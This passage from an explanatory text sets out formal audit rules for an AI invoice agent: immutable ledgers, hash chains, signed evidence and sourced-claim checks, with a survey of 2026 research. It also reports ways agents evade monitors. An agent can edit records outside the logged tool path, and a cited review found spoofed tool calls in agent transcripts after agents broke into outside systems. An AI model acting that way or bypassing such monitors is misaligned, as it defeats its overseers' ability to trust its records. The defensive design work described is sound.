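The backdated entry uses the same trick as the late approval for invoice 18, and only the prefix rule catches it. The event rule is still useful because a gate can use it to hold back an edit, whereas comparing snapshots detects it only afterwards. A missing entry breaks none of the three rules, so the company still needs the response rule for payments.

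### Corrections, retention and legal hold

A ledger that nobody may change still needs corrections. If L1 has the wrong amount, the agent can add an entry L2 that supersedes it, and all three rules allow this as they stand. But if two entries both supersede L1, with different amounts, a reader can't tell which one counts. With superseded(r) for "this event writes a correction of r", the company can rule this out:

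for all r: G (superseded(r) → X G ¬superseded(r))

X is weak here too. A second correction then has to correct L2, so the corrections form a single line.

Deletion needs a time limit. The company first splits altered(r) into modified(r) and deleted(r), and keeps the event rule for modifications only. If it has to keep entries for a period T, say seven years, the deletion rule is

for all r: G (deleted(r) → once[T,∞) created(r))

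which requires that the agent created the entry at least T ago. The similar-looking condition ¬once[0,T) created(r), "nobody created it within the last T", is dangerous on a short trace. If the trace begins on 1 October, an entry from September has no creation event in it. The condition is then true, and a gate would let the agent delete a record that is a few weeks old. The version with once[T,∞) is false in that case, so the gate blocks the deletion. It does assume that the company never reuses a record number, since a new entry under an old number would otherwise inherit the old entry's age.

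A legal hold is an instruction to keep all records that may matter to a lawsuit or investigation, even after the retention period ends. Let held(m) and released(m) mark the start and end of the hold for matter m, and let covers(m, r) mean that record r falls under it. The agent may delete r only if this is also true:

¬there is m: (covers(m, r) ∧ (¬released(m) since held(m)))

The variable `m` matters when two lawsuits concern the same entry, because the end of one must not lift the other's hold on it. `covers` has to test what the entry is about, because a hold on "everything about this supplier" includes entries the agent hasn't written yet. A list of record numbers from the day of the hold would miss them.

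A permitted deletion breaks both the state rule and the prefix rule as written. The state rule needs an exception for such deletions. For the prefix rule, the company can keep a separate list containing only each entry's position and digest, and leave that list intact when it deletes an entry's content.

### Rule 17a-4: unalterable or recoverable

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs the records of broker-dealers, firms that trade securities. Firms that kept these records electronically once had to use a format that nobody can rewrite or erase, according to a chart by FINRA (2022), which examines most broker-dealers. The SEC amended the rule in October 2022. A system may now use either that format or a complete time-stamped audit trail from which the firm can recreate the original of any modified or deleted record, according to the SEC staff guide *Amendments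 to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023).

These options are two different formulas. The unalterable format corresponds to the event rule. For the audit trail, let original(r, v) mean that an event writes r with content v, and recoverable(r, v) that the system can rebuild that content:

G for all r, v: (original(r, v) → G recoverable(r, v))

In both formulas, the inner G covers only the retention period. If the agent writes L1 with 4,200 euros and later changes the amount to 2,400, but the system keeps the old version, the event rule is false and the recovery rule is true.

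An unalterable record is recoverable, but recoverability alone doesn't meet the audit-trail option. The trail must also include every modification and deletion, the date and time of each action that creates, modifies or deletes the record, and, if applicable, the identity of the individual who took the action. An agent isn't an individual, so a company that copies this scheme has to decide whose identity to record when an agent makes the change. The guide requires each *system* to meet one of the two options. The formula is therefore "all records are unalterable, or all have an audit trail", which is stricter than letting each record meet either option.

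Even with an audit trail, an immutability rule must still protect the trail itself, because a person who can edit both L1 and its trail can erase the original.

Somebody also has to decide when created(r) becomes true. If it becomes true at the first draft, the agent can't fix a typing error. A note by the law firm WilmerHale, *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), explains that the audit-trail requirement applies to final records that a firm must keep. It covers a firm's daily record of purchases and sales, but not each update during the day. The invoice company could likewise make created(r) true when the agent posts an entry to the ledger.

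### Changes that never pass through the monitor

The event rule stayed true in the table when someone changed L1 directly in the database, because the trace had no event for the change. A database administrator, a nightly script or another agent can make such a change. The invoice agent can too, if it can run shell commands and the ledger is a file it can reach. The trace then contains a shell call, but the program that computes altered(L1) may check only calls to the ledger tool.

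*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) describes three ways to attach a recorder to an agent: subscribe to events that the agent's software already emits, read the transcript it keeps, or route its model and tool calls through a proxy. Each recorder captures only the calls that reach it. To miss fewer changes, the company can remove other write permissions and compute altered(r) from the database's own change log. It can also compare the ledger with an earlier state, which detects changes made by any route, provided that nobody has altered the record of that earlier state.

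### A hash chain over four entries

A hash chain computes a code, called a digest, for each entry from the entry and the previous code. Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same code. A toy function simple enough to work by hand multiplies the previous code by 10, adds the entry's amount in euros, and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The chain starts from 0.

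| Entry | Amount | Code | Code if L2 is 590 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4,200 | 29 | 29 |
| L2 | 950 | 76 | 7 |
| L3 | 1,300 | 23 | 12 |
| L4 | 600 | 54 | 41 |

Someone now changes L2 from 950 to 590 euros. An auditor who recomputes L2's code gets 7, but the log has 76. If the forger replaces 76 with 7, the check fails at L3, where the auditor gets 12 and the log has 23. If the forger replaces the codes of L2, L3 and L4, every check passes. (The toy function is weak, and an amount of 1,047 for L2 would give 76 as well. With SHA-256, a forger has no practical way to find such a substitute.)

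A check that reads only the log can't reject the forgery without also rejecting an honest log, because an honest system would have produced the same log if L2 had been 590 euros from the start. The same problem arises if someone removes L4, because what remains is the honest log as it was before the agent wrote L4.

The auditor therefore needs a value from outside the log to compare it against. Suppose the company sends the auditor the code 54 and the number of entries, 4, on the day the agent writes L4. Months later, when the log has nine entries, the auditor recomputes the code at the fourth entry and compares it with 54. A change to any of the first four entries gives a different code, and a log with fewer than four entries fails the check. The check doesn't cover entries five to nine until the company sends the next code.

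Signing each code with a key that the forger doesn't have prevents the rewrite but not the shortening. The log that ends at L3 still has its valid signed code, 23, so only someone who knows that a later code exists can tell that an entry is missing.

A Merkle root commits to the same four entries through a tree. With the toy function, the amounts alone give the codes 29, 77, 39 and 18. Each pair then gives a new code, ten times the left one plus the right one, again modulo 97:

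- L1 and L2: 29 and 77 give 76.
- L3 and L4: 39 and 18 give 20.
- The root: 76 and 20 give 4.

If L2 becomes 590, its code becomes 8, the first pair's code becomes 7 and the root becomes 90. The tree is more practical than the chain when an auditor wants to check one entry. To prove that L2 is in the log, the company shows L2 and the codes 29 and 20, and the auditor recomputes 76 and then the root, 4, without seeing the other entries. With the chain, the auditor would need every entry after L2. For a log of a million entries, the tree proof needs about 20 codes. But a forger can recompute a root as easily as a chain, so the auditor still needs the earlier root from elsewhere.

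The commitment should also include the number of entries. *A2A-CaseVerify* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026), a verifier for work that agents of several organisations do together, builds the tree by pairing codes from left to right and duplicating the last one when a level has an odd number. A three-entry log therefore has the same root as a four-entry log that adds a second copy of the third entry, which in a ledger would be a double booking. The verifier separately checks for repeated event identifiers.

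### An audit log with a proof

A system can also make the prefix rule true by design. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, presents a design called Agentic Redux, in which agents can only propose changes. A single program, the meta-agent, works out the state that a proposal would produce and checks it against a fixed list of rules. It then approves the proposal, rejects it or escalates it to a person, and it alone writes to the log. Sterling describes the system in a typed lambda calculus, a small formal programming language, and proves an audit-log theorem with five clauses:

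1. Each approval adds one log entry, with the tag "approved", the action and the time.
2. Each rejection or escalation adds one entry with the matching tag, the action, the time, the rule that failed and the explanation.
3. No other step changes the log.
4. After every step, the old log is a prefix of the new one.
5. Each decision makes the log exactly one entry longer.

Clause 4 is the prefix rule, and clauses 3 and 5 add that the log grows only when a decision is made, by one entry each time. If the invoice agent proposes a payment above the supplier's limit and a rule forbids it, the log gains exactly one entry, which records the refusal and the rule that caused it.

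The theorem holds for every well-typed program, every starting state and every sequence of outside responses, including the output of a manipulated language model. It assumes that the system takes one step at a time and that the log changes only through the steps of the calculus. It therefore doesn't cover an administrator who edits the log file directly, which a monitor of tool calls would also miss. Sterling also assumes that the surrounding software works and records outside signals faithfully, and recommends an independent monitoring layer because real programs have bugs.

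The proof is short because Sterling defined the three decision steps so that each appends one entry, and the clauses follow from checking each possible step. This makes the theorem credible, but most of the difficulty is in showing that the running code matches the calculus, which the theorem doesn't address. Sterling reports that a language model wrote about 90 percent of the appendix containing the proofs, and that earlier versions had errors.

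According to the paper's introduction, the log records the new state after each approval, but the formal entry contains only the action and the time. To recover the ledger as it stood on a given day, an auditor therefore has to replay all actions approved up to that day from the starting state, using the same version of the function that applies them.

An extended theorem covers a human supervisor who decides escalated cases and may override the rules. Everything else stops until the supervisor decides. Each decision adds one log entry, which identifies the supervisor and points to the escalation being resolved, and no escalation gets two decisions. When the supervisor commits a new state, the entry also lists the result of every rule check on that state, so the log shows any override. The proof that each entry points to the escalation it resolves assumes the log starts empty, but the theorem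 doesn't state this assumption. A company that restarts the system with last month's log would also have to assume that the old entries point to the escalations they resolved.

### What signed evidence supports

Papers from September and October 2026 apply hashes and signatures to whole agent processes. Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, propose a signed statement for each finished piece of work. The statement lists the result, the models and the accountable owner, and cites each agent session's log by its digest. For the invoice agent, the result could be the monthly report, and the statement would cite that month's sessions. A gate outside the agent verifies the signature and every digest before the result moves on, and blocks the result if the statement is missing. If the company later has to delete a log, for instance because it contains personal data, the signed statement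 still contains a summary of the process.

Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that the signature exposes an edited statement but doesn't prevent anyone from deleting it. A valid signature also doesn't establish that the recorder captured every session or that the recorded events are true. They cite an independent review of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face. The review found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, and a digest of such a transcript would still match. For this reason, they want the log store and the signing key to be out of the agent's reach. The paper describes the components but doesn't report them in operation.

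Alshammari and Bahsi distinguish evidence that disappears before the commitment from evidence that disappears after it. Their test case is an invented insurance claim that needs a doctor's initiation, an order, a lab result and the claim itself. When they removed the lab result after recording the root, the root no longer matched. But every hash and the root were correct when they left the result out from the start, and only a list of required events exposed the gap. The verifier accepted the complete case and rejected all 13 faulty ones, though they designed both the faults and the checks. They also note that the verifier's verdict is meaningless if an attacker supplies the root, so the root must come from a trusted source.

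The list of required events must come from a source other than the log. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) uses a coverage ratio, the number of expected events with a valid record divided by the number of expected events. On the last day of the month, the bank statement shows two payments and the ledger has an entry for one, so the coverage is 1/2. If the company took its list of expected entries from the ledger, the coverage would be 1 even though the entry for invoice 18 is missing. Even with a separate source, a ratio of 1 doesn't rule out missing records for payments from an account that nobody thought to include.

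Brömme also goes through the mechanisms one by one:

| Mechanism | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The record matches the earlier commitment | Whether the record is true or complete |
| Signature | A particular key signed the record | Whether the signer was honest or had authority |
| Commitment held elsewhere | The record existed by a certain time | When exactly the event happened, and in what order |
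| Logger | The event passed through the logging path | Whether other events went around it |

Sending a code to an outside party after every entry leaves little time for a rewrite, but it costs more and reveals more about the company's activity. Collecting a day's entries under one Merkle root is cheaper, but it gives a forger until the evening to change them. Brömme's paper, a conceptual model without an experiment, leaves open the problem of a compromised AI auditor. If the auditor's findings pass through the same infrastructure as the records it evaluates, it can produce a wrong finding that is still well-formed and signed. Brömme recommends separate keys, a separate recording path and regular human checks of samples against the underlying records. For the ledger, a person would compare a few entries each month with the invoices and the bank statement.

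## How is "every claim must cite a source" written?

An unaltered ledger doesn't guarantee a correct monthly report, because the agent can misstate an entry or cite one that it never read. The company's third rule therefore covers the claims in the report:

G for all c: (asserts(c) → there is s: cites(c, s) ∧ once retrieved(s) ∧ supports(s, c))

Whenever the agent asserts a claim c, it must cite a source s that it has already retrieved and that supports c. The version in the table of patterns did not require the source to support the claim, so the agent could satisfy it by citing any entry it had read.

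### Five levels from citation to support

A citation can fail at five levels. Each sentence in the table except the last passes its own level and fails the next.

| Level | Sentence in the report | Why it fails the next level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A citation is present | "We paid 1,900 euros on invoice 18", citing L99 | The ledger has no entry L99 |
| 2. The source exists | "Our lease runs until 2029", citing the lease | The lease is on file, but the agent never opened it |
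| 3. The agent retrieved it before the claim | "This supplier charges 40 euros for late payment", citing its terms page | The agent read the page on the 3rd, but the archived copy is from the 28th, after the supplier changed the page |
| 4. The stored copy is the one retrieved | "We paid invoice 17 before its due date", citing L1 | L1 has the amount and the payment date, but no due date |
| 5. The source supports the claim | "We paid 4,200 euros on invoice 17", citing L1 | It passes all five |

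Even the last sentence can be false. If the agent booked the wrong amount, L1 supports the claim and both are wrong.

The formula includes levels 1, 3 and 5. Level 2 follows from level 3, provided that retrieved(s) is true only when the call returned the document and not an error message. Level 4 needs an addition. Let retrieved(s, v) mean that the agent retrieved s with content v, and stored(s, v) that the company's archive has s with that same content:

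G for all c: (asserts(c) → there are s, v: cites(c, s) ∧ once retrieved(s, v) ∧ stored(s, v) ∧ supports(v, c))

A program can compare the two copies by their digests. The support predicate now applies to the content v, because a page may support a claim when the agent reads it but not after the page changes.

The content v should also be the text the model saw, which may be less than the whole source. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) studied research agents that run on a personal device, varying how much of each source the same model received. Raising the limit from 400 to 1,500 characters per source increased the share of cited claims that their sources supported. If the agent's software passes on only the first 400 characters of a contract, retrieved(s) is true even if the model cites a later clause that it never saw.

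### Outdated sources and joint support

A source can also become outdated between retrieval and the claim. Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, describe an agent that checks a draft passport application and records that it is ready. The applicant then edits a required field, but the message "ready" stays in the agent's context. The same happens in the ledger if the agent reads L1, someone adds a correction, and the report still cites L1. Adding ¬once superseded(s) to the formula for ledger entries excludes this case and the case where the correction came before the agent read L1. A supplier can change its web page without causing any event in the trace, so the agent would have to fetch the page again before sending the report.

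Some claims need several sources. Suppose the ledger has four entries this month, for 4,200, 950, 1,300 and 600 euros, and the report gives the total as 7,050. No single entry supports that total, so the formula is false even if the agent cites all four. To fix this, "there is s" has to become "there is a set of sources", where the agent has retrieved and cites every source in the set, and together they support the claim. For a total, the set must also be complete. If the agent never booked the payment of invoice 18, the four entries still add up to 7,050 euros, but the company spent more than that.

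Conversely, an agent that cites L1 and three irrelevant documents passes, because the formula requires only one supporting source. The company can add a condition that each cited source contributes something to the claim. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, scores a similar condition by asking a language model whether a cited snippet contains some of the statement's key points. That test is too weak to replace the support predicate. For example, L1 contains key points of "We paid invoice 17 before its due date" but doesn't support the part about the due date.

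### Temporal parts and judgements of meaning

The rule uses only two temporal operators: G applies it to the whole run, and *once* requires retrieval to come before the claim. A program can decide cites(c, s) by parsing the report, retrieved(s, v) by reading the tool log, and stored(s, v) by comparing digests. Deciding what counts as a claim and whether a source supports it requires interpreting what the text means.

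Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classify the links in an agent's records by how they arise in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works. The software that runs the agent can log directly that a call used a document, but a person or a model has to judge afterwards whether the document supports a claim. A citation written by the agent is only the agent's own declaration, which they rate as the weakest kind of link. Checking only that a claim has a citation is therefore the easiest check and provides the least evidence.

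They also separate support from derivation. A claim derives from a source if the agent produced it by transforming the source's content, even incorrectly. If the agent reads L1 and wrongly reports 2,400 euros, the claim derives from L1, but L1 doesn't support it. The agent may also take the right amount from an email and cite L1 afterwards, in which case L1 supports the claim, but the claim doesn't derive from L1. The sourcing formula accepts this as long as the agent retrieved L1 earlier. That is enough for someone who only wants to check the amount, but an engineer who wants to know what influenced the agent needs a different test, such as running the agent again without L1.

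Alglave and Cousot define separate predicates for what a message asserts, whether a source supports it, and whether a user may rely on it. In their definition, a reliable claim must have a supporting source and also follow from accepted knowledge of the field. The second condition would rule out the case where L1 itself is wrong. They note that a pointer to a source can be evidence that the source was retrieved or cited, but doesn't establish that it was current, official, complete or correctly interpreted.

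Their framework takes the support relation as an input, so whoever builds the application has to supply and justify it. In one of their examples, an app stores a clear and a blurred passport scan as the same thumbnail, but only the clear scan supports the claim that the digits are readable. A support check that uses only the thumbnail can't distinguish the two scans. For the same reason, the invoice agent's support predicate should check the retrieved entry itself, not a summary of it.

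### Splitting the report into claims

The variable c ranges over claims, and one sentence in the report can contain several. "We paid invoice 17 early and so kept the discount" contains two, and L1 may support only one of them. The checker has to give both the same verdict unless it splits the sentence. When it splits sentences, it also has to restore missing context. For example, it can't check "It was the largest payment of the month" until it replaces "it" with "invoice 17".

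Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, split reports by sentence. Language models often put one citation at the end of a passage, so the parser also applies it to the preceding sentences that have none. This rule affects which level a sentence fails. Suppose a report says "We paid invoice 17 early. The amount was 4,200 euros", with a citation of L1 at the end. Without the rule, the first sentence has no citation and fails level 1. With it, the sentence fails level 5 instead, because L1 has no due date. The rule therefore lowers the rate of uncited claims and raises the rate of unsupported ones for the same report.

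Someone also has to decide which sentences need a source. *DEEPRUBRIC* instructs a language model to require a citation for concrete facts, numbers, comparisons and attributions. The model exempts introductions, transitions, restatements of the question and summaries that follow cited claims. The exemption for summaries is reasonable, but it can let an unsourced claim through. The agent might write "Overall, we stayed within budget" after a list of correctly cited payments. If the checker classifies this as a summary, asserts(c) is false and the rule holds without any source for the budget.

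### Elkoussy and Perez's grounding predicate

To avoid these judgements, Elkoussy and Perez replaced the support predicate with a simpler test. An answer is grounded if every entity it mentions, such as a file path or a function name, occurs in some tool output. A program can extract the entities from the answer and from the tool results, then compare the two lists. This check gives the same result every time and takes almost no computation.

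A claim can pass this test and still misreport its source. L1 contains the numbers 17 and 4,200, so the sentence "We paid 17 euros on invoice 4,200" would count as grounded.

They tested the predicate on 16 open-source Python projects, with ten questions per project about where a particular function or class is defined. Three models answered using tools for listing directories and reading files, under both a default prompt and a strict one. The strict prompt told the model to rely only on files it had read and to reply that it didn't know if it couldn't find the answer. Two runs per setting produced 1,917 valid traces.

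| Model | Prompt | Grounded, correct | Grounded, incorrect | Ungrounded, correct | Ungrounded, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Default | 3.4% | 48.4% | 7.5% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Strict | 4.1% | 50.6% | 3.8% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Default | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Strict | 0.3% | 3.4% | 59.4% | 36.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Default | 0.0% | 1.6% | 48.8% | 49.7% |
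| Gemma-4-31B | Strict | 3.4% | 9.7% | 44.7% | 42.2% |

Almost no answer was both correct and grounded. The two larger models were right about half the time, but their correct answers were nearly always ungrounded. The smallest model tended to give answers that were grounded but wrong. In many of these, it read the wrong file and then named that file as the location, so the path in the answer appeared in the tool output.

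Elkoussy and Perez interpret correct but ungrounded answers as a sign that the models answered from memory, but such answers could also come from tool output. The implementation counts only the contents of files that the agent opened, so if an agent sees the right path in a directory listing and reports it, the answer counts as ungrounded. The results by project popularity also fit poorly with the memory explanation. Models should remember famous projects best, yet under the default prompt they gave correct but ungrounded answers to 51.3 percent of questions about the least popular projects and 22.9 percent about the most popular. (The main text describes the opposite trend from the detailed table.) Famous projects are also larger, which makes a function harder to find, so these results don't establish how much the models relied on memory.

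They then gave another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the question, the answer and the full trace, and asked it whether the trace supported every claim. This judge and the predicate agreed on 77.6 percent of traces, but they would have agreed on about 75 percent by chance because both rejected most answers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.09.

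The predicate accepted 20.9 percent of answers and the judge 6.4 percent. The two methods agreed on 77.6 percent of traces, so they must both have accepted about 2.5 percent. The judge therefore accepted an answer that the predicate rejected in nearly 4 percent of traces, which is about 60 percent of everything the judge accepted. A likely reason is that the judge's instructions let any tool result count, including directory listings. These rates contradict Elkoussy and Perez's conclusion that the judge treats the predicate as necessary but not sufficient.

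### Why refusals pass

An answer of "I don't know" contains no file path or function name, so the grounding predicate is true. The sourcing formula also holds vacuously for a report without claims, because there is no claim that needs a source.

Refusals account for most of the larger models' apparent improvement under the strict prompt. Gemma-4-31B's share of grounded answers rose from about 2 to 13 percent, but 71.4 percent of its grounded answers under that prompt were refusals. For Qwen3.5-397B, 91.7 percent were refusals, or roughly 11 of 12 answers. The prompt also made Qwen3.5-397B open about seven more files per question, and its accuracy rose by ten percentage points, but the grounding score hardly reflects either change.

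The company can repair the rule with a second requirement that the report must answer certain questions, such as how much the company paid in total and which invoices are still open. Let required(q) mean that question q is on this list:

for all q: G (send ∧ required(q) → answered(q) ∨ (declined(q) ∧ once searched(q)))

The second rule says that when the agent sends the report, each required question must have either an answer or a statement that the agent searched for a source and found none. If the agent had to answer every question and the lease was missing from the files, it couldn't honestly satisfy both rules and might invent a source. Allowing the statement fixes this. An empty report still breaks the second rule and an unsourced answer still breaks the first, but an honest "no source found" satisfies both.

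This requirement is a safety property because a breach is visible as soon as the agent tries to send the report, so a gate can hold the report back. A report that declines every question after a quick search would still pass, so the company should count declined questions separately. Like the sourcing rule, the requirement depends on a judgement of meaning, in this case whether a claim answers a question.

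### Pramāṇa: claims with a type and a check

The agent can avoid some of the problems of splitting and judging text by outputting each claim as a structured record. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, proposes a standard format for such records, named after the term for a means of valid knowledge in classical Indian philosophy. Each record contains the claim, who made it and when, and the details that someone else needs to check it. The check returns "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable". There are four types of claim:

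| Type | Example from the monthly report | Check | Same verdict every time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | "We paid 4,200 euros on invoice 17" | Fetch L1 and compare the amount | Yes |
| Citation | "The contract allows 30 days for payment", with a quote | Fetch the contract and look for the quote | Yes |
| Inference | "Invoice 17 qualified for the discount", from two earlier claims | Apply the stated rule again | Only if a program such as a rule engine or theorem prover applies it |
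| Analogy | "This invoice resembles May's duplicate" | Compute the similarity again | Only with a fixed measure of similarity |

If a language model checks an inference or an analogy, repeating the check may give a different verdict. The record preserves the inputs and the original verdict, so an auditor can at least repeat the check and see whether the verdicts differ.

For measurements, the check tests whether the source supports the claim by comparing the amount in the claim with the amount in the ledger, so no one has to interpret any text. However, it checks only the structured record, and the sentence in the report could still differ from that record. If the record has 4,200 euros for invoice 17 and the agent writes "4,200 euros in bank fees", the check still passes. The company can prevent this by generating such sentences from the records with a fixed template.

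In Kadaboina's worked example, which concerns an insurer's underwriting policy, the verifier fetches the policy again, checks that it contains the quoted excerpt, and compares its digest with the one recorded at retrieval. This kind of check would accept "We paid invoice 17 before its due date" with an accurate quote of the amount from L1, even though the amount doesn't show when the invoice was paid. It therefore covers only the first four levels. The verifier must also reject a claim if its source has changed at all, so correcting a typing error on a supplier's page would invalidate every citation of that page unless the company had kept the earlier version.

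One rule for checking analogies is very weak when the agent records no similarity score. The verifier then returns "verified" as long as it can compute a score, even a very low one. Kadaboina recommends that regulated companies require a recorded score.

Kadaboina used model checking, an exhaustive search of all the states that a system model can reach, to test the life cycle of a claim. The model, written in TLA+, has four actions: an agent emits a claim, a verifier checks it, someone suppresses it, or the system shows it to a person. The search looked for breaches of five rules:

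- An agent emits each claim at most once.
- Each claim has a single verification state and reaches a final one at most once.
- The audit trail records every final verification, suppression and disclosure.
- A claim shown to a person has entries for its emission, verification and disclosure.
- No claim is both suppressed and shown.

The fourth rule is similar to the approval rule but requires verification instead of approval: shown(c) → once verified(c). The search covered 38,563 states in three versions of the model, each with two claims and an audit trail of at most six entries, and found no breach. A search of a larger version, with three claims, also found no breach before it ran out of computing capacity after 166 million states. None of the five rules covers whether a source supports a claim, so the result supports the bookkeeping around the checks but not their accuracy. The format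 is also untested in practice. The underwriting example used small test programs in place of the insurer's records, rule engine and policy store.

### How often do citations support their claims?

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured the second level, whether the source exists. Of the links collected from ten commercial systems, 5 to 18 percent didn't open, depending on the system. For 3 to 13 percent, the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy either, so the system had probably invented the address, though some of these pages may have existed without being archived.

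The two numbers differ because pages disappear. For one of OpenAI's research agents, 10.1 percent of links didn't open, but archived copies show that about two thirds of those had once been real pages. This is another reason to keep a copy of what the agent retrieved.

This level is relatively easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of broken links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing flagged links. A gate that holds back the report until every link passes works whether or not the model acts on the tool's results. It would have trouble on the open web, where paywalls and blocks on automated access left 10 to 20 percent of links unclear. Checking that a ledger entry exists takes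 only a simple database lookup.

Current systems do badly at citing sources that support their claims. Onweller and colleagues had 14 models write cited reports on 130 research questions. For each citation, they tested whether the link worked, then had a language model judge whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows results for six of the 14 models.

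| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who opens the link and glances at the page will usually find nothing wrong, even when the page doesn't support the sentence. When Onweller and colleagues let models make up to 150 tool calls for research instead of 2, the share of facts supported by the cited source fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and on-topic pages stayed above 92 percent throughout. The researchers' explanation is that a model with more material is more likely to mix up which source contained which fact.

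The support figures may be too low. The parser's rule for uncited sentences assigns some citations that the model may not have intended, and the judge counted uncertain cases as unsupported. The relevance judge received only 5,000 characters of each page, and if the fact judge had the same limit, it would have missed support further down. Newer models may also do better. None of this easily explains why support fell as tool calls increased, since the same method produced the figures at both ends of the range. The invoice agent works with short, structured entries and should make fewer errors than an agent that summarises web pages. But its report also combines many sources, and the tested models did worst under that condition.

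A report can support its claims well and still leave out much of its subject. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, showing the model more of each source improved support, but trustworthy coverage, a separate measure, stayed near 0.22 because the search step found too few of the right sources. The sourcing formula would hold for every supported claim in such a report, and only the second requirement, about questions the report must answer, would reveal what was missing.

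### How reliable are automatic support checkers?

The figures from Onweller and colleagues rest on a model's judgement, which they calibrated by reviewing 50 to 100 verdicts by hand. They cite AttributionBench (2024), a test set for support checkers, on which even a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task reached a macro-F1 of only 80 percent. Macro-F1 is an accuracy-like score that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims. Today's models are probably better, but the test sets also have problems. Onweller and colleagues also cite Seo and colleagues (2025), who compared fact checkers on 14 benchmarks and found that ambiguous labels considerably changed the ranking. People often disagree about whether a passage supports a claim, so a checker's measured accuracy depends partly on whose labels it is scored against.

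Kadaboina found a similar dependence in a pilot that used program code instead of citations. Three Anthropic models decided by majority vote whether each program had a bug. They flagged 5 percent of the supposedly correct programs in one collection and about 42 percent in another. Part of the difference arose because some reference programs in the second collection had real defects that its tests had missed. Kadaboina had also used some of the same problems to choose the prompts, so the figures are rough.

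Adding judges helps less than it seems to, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025), cited in the same paper, compared more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. A judge may therefore misread a ledger entry the same way the agent did.

Even a fairly good checker would raise many false alarms on the monthly report. Suppose the report has 100 claims, 95 of them properly supported, and the checker is right 80 percent of the time on both supported and unsupported claims. It would flag 4 of the 5 unsupported claims, but also 19 of the supported ones. If a gate blocked the report at every flag, 19 of the 23 blocks would be mistaken, and an agent that had to remove every flagged claim would delete a fifth of its supported claims.

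The company can reduce the number of claims that need such a checker by comparing amounts, dates and invoice numbers directly with the ledger. For the remaining claims, a person can start with the ones the checker flags, reading each next to its cited passage. In the example, the person would read 23 claims instead of 100 and find 4 of the 5 errors. The person also has to read a sample of the unflagged claims to estimate how many errors the checker misses.

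## What does a logic of obligation and permission add?

Suppose someone finds a claim without a source after the agent has sent the monthly report. The sourcing formula is false for that run, and nothing the agent does afterwards can make it true. The company still wants the agent to correct the report and to give a source for the next claim. Deontic logic has operators for what ought to happen, and a statement that something ought to happen can be true even if it doesn't happen.

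### A broken norm stays in force

Standard deontic logic compares the actual world with a set of acceptable worlds, in which everyone does what they ought to do. It has three main operators:

- OB p (obligatory): p is true in every acceptable world.
- FO p (forbidden): p is false in every acceptable world. FO p therefore means the same as OB ¬p.
- PE p (permitted): p is true in at least one acceptable world. PE p therefore means the same as ¬FO p.

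At position 6 of the example trace, the agent pays invoice 18 without approval, so pay(18) is true. FO pay(18) is also true there, because no acceptable world contains that payment. Both can be true because the actual world isn't one of the acceptable ones. G ¬pay(18), by contrast, covers the present position, so it is false wherever pay(18) is true. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a parking fine, which a driver may be obliged to pay and still not pay.

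The difference matters when one rule refers to the breach of another. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, tries to write such a rule in LTL, using G for the prohibition. For ledger entry L1, a rule of this kind would be

(G ¬altered(L1) ∧ altered(L1)) → F restored(L1)

The condition before the arrow can never be true, because G ¬altered(L1) rules out an alteration now. The formula is therefore true on every trace, including one where the agent alters L1 and never restores it. If FO altered(L1) replaces G ¬altered(L1), the condition becomes true exactly when the agent breaks the rule.

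### The three rules with OB and FO

Let valid(x) mean that action x has an approval that meets all the conditions of the approval rule, and sourced(c) that claim c has a retrieved and supporting source. The three rules become:

| Rule | Deontic form |
|---|---|
| Approval | for all x: G (irreversible(x) ∧ ¬valid(x) → FO exec(x)) |
| Unaltered records | for all r: G (prev once created(r) → FO altered(r)) |
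| Sourced claims | for all c: G (asserts(c) → OB sourced(c)) |

A breach doesn't make any of these formulas false. To find a breach, a monitor looks for a position where both FO exec(x) and exec(x) are true, and it checks the other two rules in a similar way. It finds the same positions as it would with the temporal versions, so the deontic operators add nothing to breach detection.

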